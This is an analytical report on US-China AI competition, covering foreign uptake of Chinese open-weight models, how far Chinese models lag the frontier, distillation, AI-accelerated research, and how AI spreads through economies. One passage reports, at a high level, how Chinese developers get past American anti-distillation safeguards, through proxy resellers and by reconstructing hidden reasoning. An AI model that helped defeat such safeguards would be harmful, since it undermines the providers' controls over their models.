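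China offers other countries something different. In its AI Plus policy, the State Council calls AI an "international public good" and promises open-source technology and help for developing countries. Xi repeated this in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending. A new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was launched at the same conference. Lim and Wen report that many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. An account linked to Chinese state television wrote that China wanted to explore "another order".

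Beijing wants influence as well as goodwill. Giving models away also makes sense for a country whose models trail the best, because its companies would struggle to charge as much as the leading developers.

### Who builds on Chinese models

Many foreign developers have taken up the Chinese offer. Brookings reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 2026, new models adapted from Chinese ones also outnumbered those adapted from American ones. In the Carnegie Endowment article *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) reports more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's models.

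Munga thinks Washington is so focused on building the most advanced model that it is neglecting a second race, over whose models the world uses. She argues that African developers care more about cost, access and control than about who leads at the frontier. Developers have to pay for each use of a closed American model and can change only what the provider allows, but they can adapt a Chinese open-weight model to a local language and run it without those fees.

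This is happening in richer countries too. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap".

The counts of adapted models show developer interest but are only a rough guide to use. One developer can upload ten versions of a model that hardly anyone runs, while another adapts a model once for a service with millions of users. The counts are also worldwide, so they can't show how far Munga's argument holds in Africa, where she describes one case in detail.

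### How easily they can switch

Munga's African case is also good evidence that a lead in foreign users can be fragile. Developers in Uganda built Sunflower, a multilingual model, by adapting Qwen 3, but they used Google's open-weight Gemma models for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 and needed less compute to run. They could also run on phones and handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well. Munga concludes that developers choose "what China offers" and would choose American models if those served them better.

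Switching was presumably fairly easy because the developers could train a second model on the language data they had already collected. Something similar has happened to Meta's Llama models on a much larger scale. Brookings calls them the former industry standard for open models and says that Qwen has overtaken them in popularity, which suggests that users of free models don't stay loyal.

A supplier has less power over customers who can switch easily. Suppose a ministry pays a foreign company $1 million a year for a closed model, and moving to another model would cost $300,000. If the company raises the price by $200,000 for a year, the ministry will pay. If it raises the price by $400,000, the ministry saves money by switching.

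The developer of an open-weight model has even less power, because the ministry already has a copy that the developer can't make more expensive or switch off. The developer can only withhold future versions. Washington's Action Plan makes part of this point when it praises open models for freeing startups from dependence on a closed provider. By that reasoning, an ally that downloads Qwen depends less on China than an ally that rents a closed American model depends on the United States.

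Countries buy data centres and cloud services as well as models. Replacing a data centre costs far more than downloading another model, and a government that has trained its staff on one company's cloud services will be reluctant to switch. Brookings says that Chinese developers give models away partly to sell services around them, and that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud businesses in emerging markets. If free models bring customers to those clouds, China could gain lasting revenue and influence. If foreigners run the Chinese models on American chips in American data centres, which the licences generally allow, much of the money goes to the United States.

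A model can also influence its users without a threat to withdraw it. The Action Plan directs a federal testing centre to check how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship. Users can retrain a model to remove some of this, but a developer who chose the model because it was free may not bother.

Winning foreign market share therefore seems to bring little benefit on its own, at least for open-weight models. American closed models and full packages should make buyers more dependent on their suppliers, but that may also make foreign governments more wary of buying them.

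### Whether the two countries are in one race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, titled his paper on the AI race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the strong version of the race, in which the leader gains a permanent advantage. He lists several assumptions behind it, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He does consider it plausible that such a point exists.

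The sceptics question whether both countries are heading for that threshold. If only the United States is, it could still gain a decisive advantage over China, but it would have much less reason to hurry. The documents partly support this view, since the State Council's targets with deadlines are for the use of AI, and Trump's finish line has no Chinese counterpart.

Brookings bases a similar argument on what Chinese companies do. American companies are betting heavily on AGI, while most Chinese companies talk about it less and work on efficiency, adoption and physical products. ByteDance and ZTE, for example, have launched a phone with an assistant that operates apps as a person would. Alibaba stores its models' parameters less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without much loss of performance. Such savings could also let models run on personal devices. These products are still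 immature, and agentic phones have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat.

Brookings gives two reasons for the difference. One is Chinese government policy, which could last. The other is that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money, so they may be running a different race only because they lack the resources for the American one. If so, more chips might bring them into the race for AGI. Beijing's decision to hold back most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved is weak evidence against this, because a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken them.

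Some Chinese laboratories name AGI as their goal. Brookings mentions Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in it. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies that openly aim for superintelligence and cite a Bloomberg headline in which Wu calls AGI the company's primary objective. Alibaba is pursuing AGI while also supplying Qwen, the models that many foreign developers adapt. Executives may talk about AGI partly to attract staff and investors, but American executives have the same motives, and few people doubt that their laboratories are pursuing it.

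The lack of AGI targets in Chinese plans is weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing AGI. The State Council addressed its AI Plus plan to provinces and ministries, which can put AI into clinics and farms but can't do much to invent AGI. A government with a serious AGI project might also keep it secret.

Government plans can't settle which race either country is running, because companies make most of the decisions. The Action Plan says the government's job is to create conditions for private companies to innovate. It calls for leading American open models but lets developers decide whether to release them, and most of the best American models are still closed. Brookings counted $650 billion of AI spending announced for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. What they buy with it will affect America's position more than Trump's description of the race, and Alibaba's pursuit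 of AGI may matter more than the State Council's silence about it.

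## Whether a lead in frontier models lasts

Alibaba and some other Chinese companies may well be trying to build the most capable AI, but what the United States gains by building it first depends on how soon they can match it. If they catch up within months every time, being first brings only short advantages, and how well each country uses its AI matters more. If the lead grows, being first may matter most, because a large enough lead could bring the dominance that Aschenbrenner expected.

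### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of who made them. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the comparison is also some evidence about the gap between countries. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last day on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When the researchers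 required a higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

The gap in points suggests that six months is more accurate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

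AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. But AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

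Developers tend to report shorter lags than outside testers do. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, when both were nearly new. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old.

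Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the same argument in July. In Moonshot's own results, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind on hacking, Chris McGuire writes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
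|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026, overall | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, July 2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
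| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because anyone can train a model to do well on them. On a public test of fixing software, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 81% and GLM-5.2 at 75%. On a private CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 78% and 42%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that this figure may be unreliable, because some private testers may run open models through outside hosts that serve them badly.

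American companies also often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead. Those two months matter if the race is for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

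Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is a gap in scores, which can be close even when the models differ greatly in ability. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test could hardly have shown a gap in ability if there was one.

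### What a lag in months leaves out

Even on a single index, the lag depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag is therefore eight months if measured from the release of GPT-5, but about five if measured from when an American model moved clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6's score.

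scaling01 distinguishes between looking backward and looking forward in this way. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI look backward, by asking how old the American model is that a Chinese model matches today. The lead that matters for a race is how long the follower will need to match today's best American model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. The two numbers agree if both sides keep progressing at the same steady rate, but they come apart if the leader speeds up.

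A constant lag can also mean a growing gap in ability. Suppose the longest task a model can complete, in hours of human work, doubles every four months, and the follower always trails by four months. When the leader's models can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do 8-hour tasks. A year later, the leader's models can do 128-hour tasks and the follower's can do 64-hour tasks. The leader's models can still do tasks twice as long, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64. On Epoch's index, which has risen by a steady number of points a year, the same lag would be a constant gap in points.

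How much the growing gap is worth depends on the job. If breaking into a certain network takes 12 hours of work, the leader can do it at the start and the follower can't. Four months later both can, and the leader's ability to do far longer jobs gives it no advantage on that one. The leader keeps an advantage only as long as there are valuable jobs that it can do and the follower can't.

### How followers catch up

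Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a laboratory with fewer chips can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Only its own inventions could put it ahead, though catching up by the other two routes might make it easier to overtake the leader later. Ho adds that a trick closes the gap only if it helps the laboratory with few chips more than the one with many.

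Published methods often don't narrow a lead, because the leader can use them too. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's cheaper way for models to process long texts, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a House committee, but American companies can read the same papers. Copying still spares a follower the leader's failed experiments. Much of what a follower needs is never published, but some of it spreads when researchers change jobs or return to China, and through gossip between companies. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also lists espionage, smuggled chips and the purchase of training environments, which are sets of automatically scored practice tasks for models. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often cut the price of the newest environments sharply after a few months, so a laboratory that can wait gets similar training for less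 money.

Distillation passes Ho's test much better. Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, defines it as prompting one model to produce outputs that are used to train another. It has many ordinary uses, such as making smaller versions of a developer's own models (CNAS, 2026). It becomes contentious when a company trains on the outputs of a rival's model without permission.

The leader can't gain in the same way, because it has no better model to learn from. It has to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from what works. American companies now use more than half their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower, by contrast, can train on a stronger model's finished answers. The same article describes a small DeepSeek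 model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September it had counted over 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected in five months. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. Programming suits distillation because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, and AI research is mostly programming.

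### How much of the catch-up is distillation

The most careful estimate, which ChinaTalk explains, comes from the Institute for Progress, the think tank that opposes chip sales to China. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates from DeepSeek's experiments and other scarce evidence that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, or half. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

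Half of the predicted lead seems too much to attribute to distillation alone. If compute predicts 13 months and distillation takes off 6.5, the remainder almost equals the seven-month lag that Epoch measured. That leaves no effect for published methods, staff who move, cheap training data or good Chinese researchers, all of which surely help. ChinaTalk treats distillation as one part of "drafting", a term taken from cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, and thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. But if the lead is nine months once unreleased models are counted, a 13-month prediction leaves only four months for all drafting combined. The 13-month figure could also be wrong.

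The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the larger estimates. It accepts that distillation, or training on a frontier model's outputs, is a very good way to get a new model started on reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access would slow that progress much. This is plausible for a laboratory whose own model is strong enough to produce training data. It is harder to reconcile with the trouble Chinese companies take to get American outputs.

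American companies have begun something close to an experiment on whether a lead lasts longer when models are harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk collection of their models' outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on those outputs, by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

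Chinese developers have ways around this. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When developers use Claude to write software, their own machines carry out most of the steps, so they can't be hidden in the same way.

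Some observers think the gap is already widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports an estimate that it could grow to nine months, from between three and six. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so part of the difference may come from the new tests. Washington tightened its rules on chip rental at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. Nobody can yet tell how much of any widening comes from distillation and how much from compute.

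### Whether the lead could compound

All of this concerns the follower's speed, but the case for racing depends more on how fast the leader advances once it has AI doing its research.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI doubles the pace of its research, while the follower's pace stays the same. Over the next six months the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes six. The leader is now ten months of the follower's progress ahead. In general,

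lead after t months = starting lead + (s − 1) × t

where s is the leader's pace divided by the follower's. After a year, the lead in this example is 16 months.

The usual tests would miss most of this at first. For the first four months, a backward-looking test would show no change, because the follower would still be covering ground that the leader had covered at the old pace. After six months, the follower would have reached the level that the leader reached one month after its speed-up, so the test would show a lag of five months instead of ten. The fairly steady lags of 2026 therefore can't rule out a speed-up that began in the last few months.

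The example leaves out copying, which should help the follower more the further behind it is. Suppose copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The leader would then be about seven months ahead after half a year, and its lead would level off at ten months, when the follower would regain a month's progress every month by copying. To keep pulling away, the leader would have to keep speeding up or protect itself much better against copying. The follower could also use its own models for research once they were good enough, though it has far fewer chips.

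Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure may be inaccurate, but the rise would be very fast even if the figure were only roughly right.

Having AI do a quarter of the work would fall well short of doubling the pace of research. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would take 74% as long and research would run about 1.35 times as fast. At that rate, a four-month lead would grow to about six months after half a year. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The estimated speedup could be too low, because AI can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for. But it is consistent with Anthropic's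 finding, also from September, that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Cunningham and co-authors, also writing in September, concluded that better AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough to make progress self-accelerating. The steady rise in Epoch's index supports this conclusion, since the index should eventually climb by more than 14 points a year if progress were accelerating itself.

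These findings may already be out of date. tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December) thought recent updates pointed to powerful AI arriving sooner than people had expected. They cite, among others, METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. CFR had suggested in its discussion of DeepSeek V4 that this kind of speedup might be widening the gap. Anthropic claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it wants on Chinese rivals. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert 2026), the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert and Denain, who leads Epoch's Insights team, both stress their uncertainty about where AI is heading.

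### What would settle it

The gap could widen because the lead compounds or because American restrictions slow the follower down. The leader's pace would distinguish the two. If the frontier keeps rising by about 14 points a year while the Chinese lag grows to about 13 months and stops there, the restrictions are probably responsible, since the Institute for Progress expected that lag from compute alone. If the frontier rises at twice its old rate for a year or so, and the gap in points keeps growing, the lead is compounding.

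Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models when AISI tested it in April 2026, so the time Chinese models take to match it will help show whether a lead lasts. If they match it on the same simulated networks by February 2027, the lag will be within the ten-month maximum that AISI measured in 2025, and the case that leads compound will look weak. If none has matched it by the end of June 2027, the lag will be longer than any Epoch has recorded since 2023. Testers would then need to compare how fast frontier models improved before and after April 2026, including models that American companies were using internally but had not released.

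## How fast AI spreads through an economy, and which country uses it more

The economic value of a lead in frontier models depends on how fast a country can put them to work. People disagree about whether that will take years or decades, and about which country already uses AI more.

### Why use lags behind capability

The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products built on those methods). Adoption and diffusion come after both, and diffusion may require firms, social norms and laws to change.

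Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because it could simulate the game and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way. Better software lets them drive in more places, and the data from that driving improves the software. But this took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand the driving only a little in each round.

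Products can also fail in ways their makers don't notice. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, at which point the prediction was no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also studied about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as those about insurance or the risk of reoffending. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

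In ordinary offices, one obstacle is that much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so developers may have to learn what works separately in each industry, or even in each firm. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the parts of a job AI speeds up are often not the parts that slow the work down, because earlier software has already taken much of the available gain. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work, which suggests it doesn't expect its models to spread by themselves.

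Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if AI research speeds up enormously, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote to the later essay that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore also have a reason to doubt the long delay.

### Whether AI can do the work of adopting AI

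The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a human assistant. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists to connect it and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type in a treatment plan. The group therefore thinks AI can enter a profession without a decision by its institutions, and that the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

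AI agents could shorten the delay further by doing some of the work engineers do to fit AI into each firm. The AI Futures Project briefly makes this argument about factories, which it admits are harder to change than offices. It expects AI to help with the technical problems and the paperwork.

Agents may also need more from an organisation than chatbots do. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but an agent that negotiates purchases needs access to the company's accounts, a spending limit and a manager who answers for its mistakes. An agent can draft the rules for its own use, but someone with authority still has to approve them.

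Software is a good place to look for evidence, because it's the field where AI agents are strongest and few regulators stand in the way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A simple calculation shows how the first two figures could fit together. If coding is a share f of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

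releases = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 2.8)

relative to before. With f at 36%, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise them by only 56%, because people would still spend as long as before on deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing it. (More coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding, so the 36% is only a rough guide.)

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bottlenecks, at least for the tools programmers were using at the time of the study. Agents might later take over reviewing and fixing too, which would shrink the share of work they can't speed up. If releases and downloads started to rise as fast as coding, that would be good evidence that AI was removing the other obstacles too.

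*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because someone who expects agents to speed up adoption in 2028 also expects slow adoption in 2026, so this year's adoption figures can't do much to distinguish the two views.

Part of the disagreement is about whose use matters. The AI Futures Project says it is mainly interested in AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, which can adopt AI without waiting for slower users such as dentists and building firms. A few bold users may be enough to produce an intelligence explosion or a cyberweapon, but the productivity of a whole economy depends on cautious users too. A few bold firms, like a single booming industry, can't raise total output much unless customers move to them or other firms copy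 them.

### Four levels of measurement

Both sides cite surveys of doctors. The AI Futures Project relies on a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an American Medical Association survey in which 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Most doctors in the same survey used AI for something, such as typing up dictated notes. Doctors answered different questions in the two studies, and people can use such figures to argue that AI is either widespread or rare in medicine.

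It helps to divide measures of diffusion into four levels.

- **Access** is whether people or firms can use AI at all.
- **Regular use** is whether they do.
- **Depth of use** is how much of their work they do with it, and how demanding that work is.
- **Gain in output** is what they produce as a result.

A high figure at one level of AI use doesn't guarantee a high figure at the next. ChatGPT had "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Most of these users had access to the best models and used AI regularly, but not in depth. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. A better product can sometimes remove an obstacle to deeper use very quickly.

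The last three levels are connected by a rough formula:

gain in productivity = share of work hours spent using AI × gain during those hours

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but workers used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, assuming people get 25% more done per hour when using AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that early buyers paid much more and may have used them far longer each day.

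The formula also shows why counting users is a poor way to compare countries. If 40% of a country's workers use AI for 2% of their hours, AI is involved in 0.8% of all work. If 20% of another country's workers use it for 10% of their hours, it is involved in 2%. The second country has half the share of users but gains two and a half times as much, if the gain per hour is the same.

### American firms and workers

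The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms were using AI at the end of June 2025 and about 18% by the end of the year. Much of that apparent doubling probably comes from a wider question. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions".

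Figures collected since the change can be compared with each other. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to early May. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* cites an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork that put the share at 21.7% by July.

Adoption is slowing, as CRE Daily says, if growth is measured in percent, but it is speeding up if growth is measured in percentage points. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. Because the base was small, that was only about four percentage points. The later rise from 18% to 21.7% took about eight months, a rate of five or six points a year. The comparison is rough because the wording of the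 question changed.

CRE Daily says AI adoption has fallen short of earlier projections. About 22% of firms expected to be using AI by the summer. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, the forecasts firms made in late 2025 came close to what they reported six months later. In 2023, however, firms had expected much faster growth than they achieved.

If the share of American firms using AI rises by six percentage points a year, half would be using it by 2031. Electric motors took the two decades after 1899 to supply about half of the power in American factories. AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did, though a factory that drew half its power from motors had changed much more than a firm where someone uses a chatbot.

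Counting the firms that use AI gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers, so they had about twice as many workers on average as other firms.

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs at 41% in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. Outside work, the share of adults using it rose from 36% to 50%. If firms that report using AI employ 32% of workers, then at least 9% of workers must be using it at firms that say they don't. That figure is rough, because the two surveys may cover somewhat different workers. But it supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI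 enters workplaces without any decision by the institution. It also suggests that much of this use is shallow, since a firm that had reorganised its work around AI would presumably know about it.

Large firms seem to be using AI more deeply, but the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings has not grown. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

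Earnings are an imperfect guide to what a country gains. When every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may force them to cut prices, so customers would benefit and the country would get richer while earnings stayed flat. Earnings could also rise without a wider benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lawyers on both sides of a case to use AI to produce more work against each other, which makes both busier without giving society better justice. McKinsey's question also can't show whether AI's effect on earnings has grown at firms where it already had one.

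According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. The American evidence shows wide and growing use, but mostly doesn't measure how deep that use is. Gains are clear for some tasks but hard to find in whole industries.

### Users and firms in China

By the official count, more than 600 million people in China, about 43% of the population, used generative AI at the end of 2025, and the total has since passed 700 million. At about the same time, half of American adults used it outside work. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the Chinese one is a share of everyone, including small children, while the American one covers only adults. If nearly all of the 600 million were adults, they would be more than half of China's adults, so the two figures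 are too close to show which country leads.

In November 2025 Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 15.4% of China's working-age population used AI, compared with 26.3% of America's. Richard Gray and Michael Gary calculate in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* that this means about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. China's official count of its users is four times as high.

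Some of the difference comes from Chinese users outside working age, but there can't be 450 million of them. More likely, the two sources count different things. An official survey might count someone who tried an app once, while a stricter method would not. As an American company, Microsoft probably also has less data on the use of Chinese apps. Its figure for the United States is only about half of what American adults report in surveys, so its method seems to give lower numbers everywhere, especially in China.

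Firms are harder to compare than people. Gray and Gary cite two surveys that asked about both countries.

The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found in July 2024 that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but that American organisations were slightly ahead in "fully implementing" it.

McKinsey's March 2025 survey is probably the better of the two because it shows how people used AI as well as whether they did. It put use at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI for work and 31% used it for both work and private purposes, compared with 15% and 42% in North America. In each region the two figures add up exactly to the total, so the 25% and 15% seem to be people who used AI only for work. If so, about the same share of people used it at work in both regions,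 and North Americans were more likely to use it privately as well.

Neither survey can be compared directly with the Census, as their American results show. SAS found 65% of American organisations using generative AI in 2024, and McKinsey found 57% in North America, while the Census, using a narrower question, found about 9% of American firms using AI in the middle of 2025. The SAS and McKinsey surveys probably reached mostly large companies and people interested in AI. Their Chinese figures are likely to be too high for the same reason, though by an unknown amount. China's 83% therefore can't be compared with America's 18%, because the two figures come from different kinds of survey.

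None of these Chinese figures measures output. China's token counts come closest to measuring depth, though video inflates them.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

In the journal article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) tried to measure which country is better at spreading technology in general, rather than AI alone. He had presented the main findings to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023. A country has a diffusion deficit if it is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Ding thinks that such a country is less likely to keep rising than its patents and laboratories suggest. His precedent is the Soviet Union, whose technological strength many observers overestimated after the Second World War because they looked at its science rather than at how it used that science.

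Ding (2023) explained his method in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. He sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while diffusion capacity included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings in each group.

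| Average world ranking, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

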